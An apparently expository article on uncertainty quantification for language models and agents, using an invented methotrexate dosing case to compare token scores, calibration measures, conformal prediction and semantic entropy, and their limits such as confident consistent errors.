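# Matching the unit of measured uncertainty to the unit of potential harm

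## Units of uncertainty and units of harm

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how much to trust a model's output. For large language models, it usually produces a score meant to indicate how likely a piece of output is to be wrong. (A confidence score is instead high when the piece is probably right.) The piece that a method scores is its unit of uncertainty, which may be a single word, the meaning of an answer, one factual claim in a long text, one action or a whole task. The unit of harm is the smallest piece of output or behaviour that does damage if it is wrong, such as a false claim that a reader believes or a payment that goes out. The two units often differ, and a score that works well for the unit of uncertainty can be poor at preventing errors in the unit of harm.

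### Tokens, steps and trajectories

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of four tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.66.

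Many scores start from these token probabilities. A common one, which *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions, is the entropy of the distribution from which the model samples its tokens. Entropy is low when one token holds nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. However, the probabilities measure how likely text is to come next, and a false statement can be a very likely continuation.

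An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with an agent that books flights. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as asking the customer a question, querying the airline's database or making a booking. It then receives a response, such as the customer's reply or a query result, and its next action depends on that response and everything before it. The agent can read the full conversation log, but it sees the database only through its tools.

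A trajectory is the record of all the steps an agent takes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write it as (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting situation, each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows. They distinguish the success of a step from the success of the task. A plan is the sequence of actions an agent intends to take.

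### An invented example: the methotrexate order

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A woman of 74 with rheumatoid arthritis is admitted to hospital with a broken hip. An AI assistant reads her record, writes a summary of twelve claims for the ward doctor and enters her medication orders. One of her drugs is methotrexate, 15 mg once a week. Her family doctor's letter lists this as "methotrexate 15 mg M", where M means Monday.

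According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019), arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, while some cancer regimens call for it daily. Between July 2014 and June 2017, the European Union had more than a hundred reports of patients who mistakenly took it daily instead of weekly, and at least 18 of them died. The causes included a health worker who read "M" as "morning" and an error in copying a patient's home treatment into a hospital admission report. The British regulator's notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) also describes such errors at every stage of treatment, from prescribing to admission and discharge.

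In the invented case, harm can arise at several points. If the summary wrongly lists the patient as taking methotrexate daily, the error hasn't harmed her yet, but it will if the doctor believes that one claim and prescribes based on it. Alternatively, the summary may be correct but the assistant enters a daily order anyway, and the order causes the harm.

Harm can also come from a whole series of actions. Suppose the assistant orders a single 15 mg dose each morning because it finds methotrexate on her list of medicines and no dose on that day's chart. A pharmacist who checked the dose on any one of those orders would find nothing wrong with it. The case report *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* (2026) describes a real patient who developed mouth sores and skin blisters after taking 15 mg on five consecutive days, although 15 mg is a standard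 dose at which toxicity is uncommon. The European Medicines Agency explains that toxicity follows exposure over time, which makes repeated daily dosing more dangerous than a single acute overdose.

Li and Zhao (2026) make a related distinction between text and action in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They argue that harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a classifier can in principle learn to detect it from the text alone. The harm of an action, however, depends on its context, above all on what the user authorised and where the instruction came from. For example, the same order for daily methotrexate can be correct for a leukaemia patient and lethal for an arthritis patient. Li and Zhao conclude that no function of the output can determine whether an action is harmful, because the model does not have the relevant information. That conclusion is too strong for the hospital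 case, since the diagnosis is in the record and the assistant can read it. But a score computed only from the words of the order cannot distinguish the two patients.

### Judging a score

The table lists the usual tests of a confidence score, with invented figures for the assistant's claims. Each claim has a confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false.

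| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Among units with confidence p, a share p is right | Of 100 claims at 0.9, 90 are true |
| Expected calibration error | Sort the units into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share that is right in each bin, and average the gaps by bin size | 100 claims at 0.9 with 80 true, and 100 at 0.6 with 60 true: ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05 |
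| Brier score | The mean of (c − Y)², lower being better | A claim at 0.9 adds 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false |
| AUROC | The chance that a random right unit has higher confidence than a random wrong one | True claims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, a false one at 0.7: two of three pairs in the right order, so 0.67 |
| Selective prediction | Answer only above a confidence threshold, and track how much gets answered and how much of that is wrong | With a threshold of 0.8 the assistant states 60 of 100 claims, 3 of them false: coverage 60%, error 5% |

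A score can do well on one of these measures and fail another. Suppose 5% of a hospital's medication orders are wrong. A system that assigns every order a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance, so it can't help find the wrong orders. Halving every confidence makes a calibrated system badly calibrated but leaves its AUROC unchanged. The Brier score reflects both faults because, as Lin and colleagues explain, one part of it measures calibration and another rewards telling easy cases from hard ones. They also warn that expected calibration error depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, sometimes enough to change which method scores best.

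Each real case has only one outcome, so an evaluator checking calibration has to group cases with similar scores and compare those scores with how often the outcome occurred. Agreement within a group does not establish that any single probability was right. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this problem with simulated cases whose exact probabilities they know, such as a memo about a company with a 12.3% chance of defaulting within the year. A hospital does not know its patients' exact probabilities, so it cannot check individual predictions this way.

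The right measure depends on the use. A pharmacist with time to check ten orders out of two hundred needs the bad ones at the top of the list, so the relevant measure is AUROC. A hospital that wants to let orders through without review needs to know the error rate among orders above the threshold, and it should set that threshold according to how much harm an error could do.

Conformal prediction turns any score into a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed probability that the set contains the true one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. The user collects perhaps 500 fresh cases with known answers, computes how badly the model fitted the true answer in each, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of those values stay under. For a new case, the method returns every candidate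 answer that stays within the cut-off. For the dosing interval, that might be "weekly" alone, or "weekly" and "daily" together. With 500 cases, the set contains the true answer with a probability between 90% and about 90.2%, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones. If the score is noise, the guarantee still holds, but the sets are too large to be useful. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) summarises a version for long answers that splits the text into claims and drops those with a risk score above the cut-off.

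The 90% is an average over cases. If nine patients in ten have routine drug lists and get 92% coverage, the tenth can have 72% and the average is still 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) shows this pattern in simulated data, where a single cut-off covered hard prompts too rarely and easy ones more often than needed. Exact coverage for each prompt is impossible without further assumptions, so the paper aims for coverage across features of the prompt, such as its difficulty. The standard guarantee is also harder to apply to agents, because it assumes that the order of cases does not matter, and the steps of a trajectory depend on one another.

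### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show why the model is uncertain, and the right response depends on the reason. If the ward doctor types "restart her methotrexate as before" and the clinic changed the dose last month, "as before" has two readings. Medical knowledge can't settle which one the doctor meant, so the assistant should ask. If the request is clear but the record gives no dosing interval, the assistant lacks a fact and should look it up in the arthritis clinic's file or leave the order to someone who knows. The technical literature usually classes ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty in the task itself, and missing knowledge as epistemic uncertainty.

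An agent can sometimes reduce uncertainty that textbooks call aleatoric, meaning irreducible. For example, asking the doctor one question removes the ambiguity in "as before". Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) therefore argue in *Position* that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty loses its meaning once an agent can ask questions, and they propose treating underspecified requests as a separate kind of uncertainty. The distinction is still useful in practice for choosing a response. Agents also face uncertainty from outside sources, such as a tool that returns stale data, and can address it by repeating the query or consulting a second source.

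Existing scores mix these causes. To separate them, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 triplets of related questions. In each triplet, one question had a single correct answer, one had several, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 scoring methods on five models. Averaged over the models, all 16 did worse when the test included more than the single-answer questions.

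The uncertainty scores were too high on questions with several correct answers and too low on ambiguous questions. If a model knows four equally good answers to a question, it gives each a probability of one quarter, and a score based on probability counts this as uncertainty. On ambiguous questions, the models tended to settle on one reading and answer it confidently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. The second error is worse for the hospital, because an assistant that picks last year's dose without mentioning that it made a choice will look sure of itself.

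GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on none of the 539 ambiguous questions, and the best of the five models asked on 19. The prompt instructed them to provide only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages asking, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models would ask in normal use. Still, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely point out the ambiguity unprompted.

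In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) detect ambiguity without using answers. They have a model list the possible readings of a request, group those that mean the same, and measure how widely the readings spread. Answers can hide ambiguity, because a model with information about only one dose may give that dose under both readings of "as before". The method raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity across three benchmarks from about 0.61 to 0.63, a small gain that leaves it too weak to rely on by itself.

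### The mismatch problem

A score can also be attached to the wrong unit, and this goes wrong in two directions.

If the unit is too small, the signal scatters or gets diluted. Suppose a model is stating that a patient takes methotrexate once a week. It might assign a probability of 0.4 to "weekly", 0.35 to "once a week" and 0.25 to "every Monday". The model looks undecided at the token level, although all three options mean the same thing. Semantic entropy addresses this by scoring meanings instead. Dilution happens when someone averages the scores of small units to cover a larger one. A token's surprise can be measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose a summary has 199 tokens with a surprise of 0.05 and one token, the dangerous word "daily", with a surprise of 3.0. The average is 0.065, compared with 0.05 without that word, and no practical threshold could catch the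 difference.

Oh and colleagues averaged token-based scores over each whole task in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, and used the averages to predict failure. Across two models and two types of task, the averages predicted failure poorly, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. Dilution may not be the whole cause, since the token probabilities may have held little information about failure to begin with.

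Measuring uncertainty in small units also misses harm that comes only from the total. Each of the five morning orders is for a normal dose, so high confidence in each dose would be justified. Asking the model for its confidence in the whole course may not solve this. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four models working through multi-step derivations rated their confidence in both the current step and the whole derivation. The two ratings differed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, and the rating for the whole derivation hardly fell as the steps went by, so it behaved like a rating of the current step.

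When the unit is too large, its score doesn't show which part could cause harm. Suppose eleven of the assistant's twelve claims have a confidence of 0.98 and the claim about methotrexate has 0.30. The mean for the summary is 0.92, which looks safe. Even if the summary got an accurate low score, the doctor would have to recheck all twelve claims, most of which could be wrong without hurting anyone. A score for the whole hospital stay has the same problem, and if it arrives at the end of the stay, the patient has already taken the tablets.

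The right unit can also change as the work proceeds. While the assistant is only writing, a false claim can do harm, so the unit is the claim. Once the assistant enters an order, the unit is the order, however good the summary was. After several days, the unit is the sequence of doses.

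## Scoring tokens

The uncertainty scores that need the least extra computation reuse the token probabilities that a language model already computes. Software can record these probabilities and combine them into a score for a word, a sentence or a whole answer.

### Five scores and their cost

Suppose the hospital assistant's summary contains a 40-token sentence that wrongly has the patient taking methotrexate daily. The model gave "daily" a probability of 0.55 and the alternative, "weekly", 0.45. It gave each of the other 39 tokens in the sentence 0.99. The table shows five common scores for the sentence. In the formulas, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it, L is the number of tokens, and logarithms are natural.

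| Score | Formula | Value in the example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | −log pᵢ | 0.60 for "daily", 0.01 for every other token | Probability of the token written |
| Token entropy | −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary | 0.69 at "daily" | Probabilities of all possible tokens |
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L | 0.37 | Probabilities of the tokens written |
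| Perplexity | exp(−(1/L) Σ log pᵢ) | 1.025 | Probabilities of the tokens written |
| Worst-token score | The smallest pᵢ | 0.55 | Probabilities of the tokens written |

Surprisal depends on which token the software picked, whereas entropy depends only on the distribution over all possible tokens. Perplexity is the length-normalised form of sequence probability. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.976. Some versions of the worst-token score use the highest entropy in a passage instead of the lowest probability.

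All five scores need only one answer, while methods that compare several sampled answers multiply the computation. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) tested whether the extra samples are worth the extra computation. Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer that the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. Across six models and three sets of questions, its average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the best of the rival methods, which drew ten answers per question.

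Access to token probabilities can be a bigger obstacle than computation. Many providers return them for the tokens written, but a user who receives only text can't compute any of these scores. For example, *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) reports token scores for the five open models tested but none for GPT-4o.

### Which rule catches "daily"

Perplexity misses the error. The geometric mean is 0.976, and it would have been 0.990 if "daily" had also had a probability of 0.99. Both values look safe. *MARS* (2024) points out that the formula gives every token equal weight, which causes the dilution described earlier.

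The sequence probability falls more, from 0.67 to 0.37. However, a correct sentence of 99 tokens at 0.99 each also has a probability of 0.37, so no threshold can flag the dangerous sentence and pass the harmless one.

The worst-token rule gives the sentence a score of 0.55 and identifies the word that the doctor should check. But it also flags harmless choices of wording. In the earlier example, a model split its probability among three wordings of the weekly dose. If it writes "weekly", the worst-token score is 0.4, which looks more alarming than the 0.55 for "daily". Entropy ranks the two cases in the same wrong order, with 1.08 for the three safe wordings and 0.69 for the choice between daily and weekly. Telling the cases apart requires comparing what the alternatives mean.

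*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such alarms are false. It divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as names and dates, of which 15% were false. Llama 3 8B then computed each unit's average surprisal. At the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false alarms, only 18% of the flagged units were false, barely more than the 15% expected from random selection. The AUROC was 0.57. Llama was scoring another model's text, so a model's probabilities for its own text might do better. The AUROC rose to 0.78 with Focus, a score that counts only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens.

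No token score helps when the model is confidently wrong. If the assistant confidently reads the "M" in the family doctor's letter as "morning", "daily" may get a probability of 0.99 like every other word.

### Length as a confounder

Dividing by length can overcorrect for the effect of length on sequence probability. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) scored translations, summaries and answers to maths problems by Llama 3.1 8B. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with output length, while perplexity and average token entropy fell. Translation quality barely changed with length, so for translation both trends were errors in the scores.

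Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and to use the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Both the 40-token sentence with "daily" and the correct 99-token sentence have a total surprisal of 0.99. If surprisal normally grows by 0.01 per token, the line predicts 0.40 for the first and 0.99 for the second, so only the first scores higher than predicted. In maths problems, longer answers are wrong more often, so removing the whole effect of length would lose useful information. For such tasks, the method adds back the link between length and quality, which requires a set of marked answers.

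Length can also distort the experiments that compare scores. To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right, and they often use a program that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. For example, if the reference is "once a week" and the model writes "She takes it once a week on Mondays according to her doctor", the answer is correct but scores only 0.4 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, because nine of its twelve words are not in the reference. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the program marks it wrong. The answer also has a low sequence probability because it is long, so the experiment counts it as an error that sequence probability successfully detected.

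Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that this happens in practice. They compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of marking answers, using four models and four datasets. Marking errors that depend on length favour some scores over others, whereas random errors would only add noise or pull every AUROC towards 0.5. The number of tokens in an answer, used as an uncertainty score, looked competitive when the marking relied on word overlap but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language model judge also agreed better with human markers on a sample of 450 answers. Older rankings of token scores that relied on word overlap are therefore suspect.

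### Longer answers

Token scores are worse at separating correct from incorrect answers when the answers are longer. Aichberger and colleagues had models answer the same questions with a short phrase and then with a full sentence, and used a language model to judge both answers. The average AUROC of their token score fell from 0.72 for phrases to 0.62 for sentences. A form of semantic entropy that ignores token probabilities fell just as far, from 0.71 to 0.61, so the decline is not specific to token scores.

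Fan and colleagues compared methods for finding false claims in biographies, which run to many sentences. On the five open models, discrimination averaged 0.64 for the highest token entropy in a claim and 0.62 for perplexity. It reached 0.85 when they counted how many other sampled answers supported the claim.

Each token's probability depends on the text so far, including its mistakes. Once the assistant has wrongly written that the patient takes 15 mg daily, "105 mg a week in total" gets a high probability. Fan and colleagues describe a model that got a person's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. When asked about the profession separately, the model gave inconsistent answers.

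### Forking tokens

If later tokens depend on earlier ones, the tokens at a few positions may decide the whole answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these forking tokens in GPT-3.5's answers. At every position, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, had the model finish the answer 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers.

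One question asked the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, continuations most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. After the model wrote "Mia Sara", nearly all continuations ended with her name. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so a score taken at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from none in a coin-flip task to 63% in a task about joining letters. Some of these changes occurred at innocuous tokens, such as an opening bracket.

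The analysis took about a million tokens per answer, and its estimates were noisy. With 30 samples, an estimated share of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two small models with 200 samples per alternative, generating 1.77 billion tokens. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving long stable stretches and a few sharp changes. Statistical smoothing cut the computation to about an eighth with little loss of accuracy overall, though it didn't help at the largest forks.

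Measuring entropy would take far less compute to find forks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. Half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "because" typically had high entropy. The team then trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but updated them only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 competition by 11.04 points but made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made results markedly worse.

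This shows that high-entropy tokens are useful for learning, but not that each one decides an answer. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the solution, and most reflect variation in phrasing. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) identified tokens that a model needs to reason correctly and found almost no correlation with entropy (below 0.07 in size on a set of maths problems). *TIDE* (2026), by contrast, found that disturbing the 5% of tokens its score ranked highest lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5%. But that score combines entropy with a second signal, so the result doesn't establish that entropy alone would find these tokens.

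Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total, so the average mostly reflects how many transition words a text contains. If the hospital set a threshold low enough to catch "daily", which has an entropy of 0.69, it would flag nearly one token in five in reasoning like Qwen3-8B's.

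### Practical uses

Token scores are still useful for deciding where to look. The assistant could highlight "daily" for the doctor, or check the alternatives at that position and find that "weekly" was nearly as likely. This takes much less computation than resampling the whole summary. Several scores for larger units also use token probabilities. Semantic entropy can add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, claim-conditioned probability compares the meanings of alternative tokens, and other methods score tool calls or combine token scores across an agent's turns.

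A threshold needs to be tested on the kind of text the system will handle. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers to trivia questions. For Llama 3 8B and a length-normalised score, thresholds set on other trivia questions missed the target by 3 percentage points on average, and thresholds set on maths problems missed it by 10. GPT-4o-mini showed no such gap. Telling a model to answer confidently also made many scores worse at detecting errors, and scores that use token probabilities worsened most on GPT-4o-mini.

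## Scoring meanings with semantic entropy

Token scores don't distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced for question answering in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), avoids this problem by having a model answer the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. The score is low if the meanings agree and high if they don't.

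### The algorithm

Suppose the hospital assistant has to state how often the patient takes methotrexate. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.
2. An entailment model, which judges whether one statement implies another, compares the answers in the context of the question. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
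3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals.

The formula is SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C), summed over the groups, where p(C) is the total probability of group C. Ten samples rarely cover everything the model could write, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) rescales the totals to add up to 1. The paper also proposes a discrete variant that sets p(C) to the share of samples in group C. This variant needs no token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text.

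Suppose the assistant gives ten answers, all worded differently. Seven mean weekly, two mean daily and one means twice a week. The discrete variant gives:

| Meaning | Answers | p(C) | −p(C) log p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Every day | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Twice a week | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The entropy over meanings is 0.80 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The entropy over the ten strings, each with a share of 0.1, is 2.30 nats, the highest value possible with ten samples. If all ten strings meant "weekly", the entropy over strings would still be 2.30 nats, but the entropy over meanings would be 0.

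Semantic entropy also corrects the earlier ranking by token entropy. Grouping the three wordings of the weekly dose lowers their entropy from 1.08 to 0, while the entropy of the dangerous choice between "daily" and "weekly" stays at 0.69.

However, the score describes the question, not the particular answer the doctor reads. It is 0.80 whether the assistant writes "weekly" or "daily" in its summary. It would also be 0.80 if seven samples meant daily and two meant weekly. A check on the sentence itself could use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.7 for "weekly" and 0.2 for "daily".

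### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and CoQA, in which the model answers from a supporting paragraph. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over wordings. On CoQA the figures were 0.77 and 0.75.

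These gains are small, and counting the distinct meanings already gave 0.79 on TriviaQA. The model's ten samples had 3.9 meanings on average when it was wrong, compared with 1.9 when it was right. The experiment used word overlap to mark answers, which Santilli and colleagues later showed can distort such comparisons. In a manual check of 200 answers per dataset, the automatic marks were right for 96% on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

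Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* provide stronger evidence. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, Google searches and maths word problems. The models answered in full sentences without supporting passages, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, while the entropy over wordings averaged 0.69. The discrete variant did about as well as the full version.

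The experiment also tested two other methods. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability the model assigns to one of them being true, averaged 0.70. Embedding regression, which trains a classifier to predict errors from the model's internal state, averaged 0.69. It did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

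### Later comparisons

Semantic entropy has a smaller advantage on newer models. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 3 models, using versions of the same five datasets. The table gives the average AUROC in both studies.

| Score | Farquhar and colleagues, six models | Zhao and colleagues, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings | 0.69 | 0.70 |
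| Embedding regression | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Kernel language entropy | not tested | 0.77 |
| SeSE | not tested | 0.80 |

P(True) overtook semantic entropy in the newer study. Farquhar and colleagues had found that P(True) improved with model size and suggested it might become more competitive. Semantic entropy's scores also varied a lot. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 0.68 on questions from Google searches but only 0.55 on maths word problems. Zhao and colleagues designed SeSE themselves, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

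Converting semantic entropy into a probability of error requires answers already marked right or wrong, and a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of error. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) shows that semantic entropy can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. On one benchmark, semantic entropy for Llama 3.2 1B had an AUROC of 0.77 but an expected calibration error of 0.45.

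A threshold on semantic entropy carries over to new kinds of question better than most other methods' thresholds do. When Bakman and colleagues tested this, semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B missed its target by about 4 percentage points with a threshold set on other trivia questions, and by 7 with one set on maths problems. It was one of only three methods out of 19 with an average miss below 10 points in every test.

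### Finer and cheaper versions

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. Kernel language entropy instead uses degrees of similarity, so two nearly equivalent answers add less uncertainty than two unrelated ones.

SeSE (semantic structural entropy) also measures how the answers cluster. An entailment model estimates how strongly each answer implies each other answer, and SeSE treats these strengths as links in a network. It then arranges the answers in a tree of groups and subgroups, choosing the tree that leaves the least entropy in a random walk along the links. The remaining entropy is the score, which is low when the answers form tidy nested clusters. With only one level of grouping, SeSE can reproduce ordinary semantic entropy, but in the experiments it worked best with two or three levels.

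All these versions need several answers to each question, although the single-answer score of Aichberger and colleagues did as well as methods that sampled ten. Kuhn and colleagues found that using more than ten samples did not significantly improve results, and Zhao and colleagues saw diminishing returns after about five. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions. These comparisons take little compute with a small entailment model, but Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their tests because it agreed well with human judgements.

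Semantic entropy probes avoid sampling when the system is in use. Liu (2026) explains in *The Alignment Tax* that a probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal state, so it needs only one pass through the model. The hospital could run it on every answer, but only if it can read the model's internal state. Even a perfect probe would repeat semantic entropy's mistakes. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tokens, rather than whole answers, by similar meaning. On a set of Google search questions, this improved on plain probability for all six models tested, for example from 0.74 to 0.78 on Llama 3 8B.

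### What counts as the same answer

The score's reliability depends on how accurately the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 grouping decisions per dataset by hand and found that the entailment model was right in more than 92% of them. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes sampling more random, lowered accuracy to 61% because many answers were nonsense.

Some errors come from the definition of sameness. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

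The methotrexate example has the same difficulty. "Every Monday" implies "once a week", but "once a week" doesn't imply Monday. A strict program would therefore split the three safe wordings into groups with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, giving an entropy of 0.56 instead of 0. The weekday matters to a nurse planning the week's medicines, but not to a doctor worried about overdose.

A looser rule can hide disagreement. For their work on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This would correctly group "every Monday" with "once a week". But suppose the assistant's first sample is "She takes it regularly". Both "daily" and "weekly" imply that answer, and neither contradicts it. Since the program compares each new answer with only one member of each group, it could put all three answers in the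 same group and report an entropy of 0.

The choice of rule also determines what semantic entropy can measure. The calculation needs only a set of outputs and a rule for deciding which are the same, so it can apply to short answers, claims or an agent's actions. The rule should depend on the harm to be prevented. For example, the hospital could count two medication orders as the same if the patient, drug, dose and interval all match, whatever the accompanying note says. A rule that ignored the interval would give a score of 0 to a mix of daily and weekly orders that were otherwise identical.

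Even with a perfect rule, ten samples can miss a rare meaning. If the assistant would write "daily" in one answer out of twenty, the chance that none of the ten samples contains it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore tests ten-sample estimates against a reference of 100 samples.

### Consistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0. If the assistant always reads the "M" in the family doctor's letter as "morning", all ten samples will mean "daily", and the score will be as low as for a correct answer, even if more samples are taken.

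Farquhar and colleagues state this limit. They built the method to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. In these errors, the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They argue that consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data, have different causes and need other methods. They also take semantic entropy's good results as evidence that arbitrary errors are a large share of all errors.

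Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured both self-consistent and inconsistent errors. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

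They then tested how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The AUROC was 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. A value below 0.5 means the wrong answers looked more certain than the right ones. This can happen because self-consistent errors have almost no variation by definition, whereas a model often varies its correct answers.

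The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can make the problem worse. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy was 0 whether the answer was right or wrong. The share rose to 79% when Liu grouped the answers by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, instead of by shared words. In a separate test, the assistant version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that all had the same meaning for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the raw model. For assistants from other model families, the share was between 0.5% and 5.5%, so the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model.

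A model can make an error consistently even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can make such errors with high certainty, including when certainty is measured by semantic entropy. Sampling less randomly hides more of these errors. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models made more errors that looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

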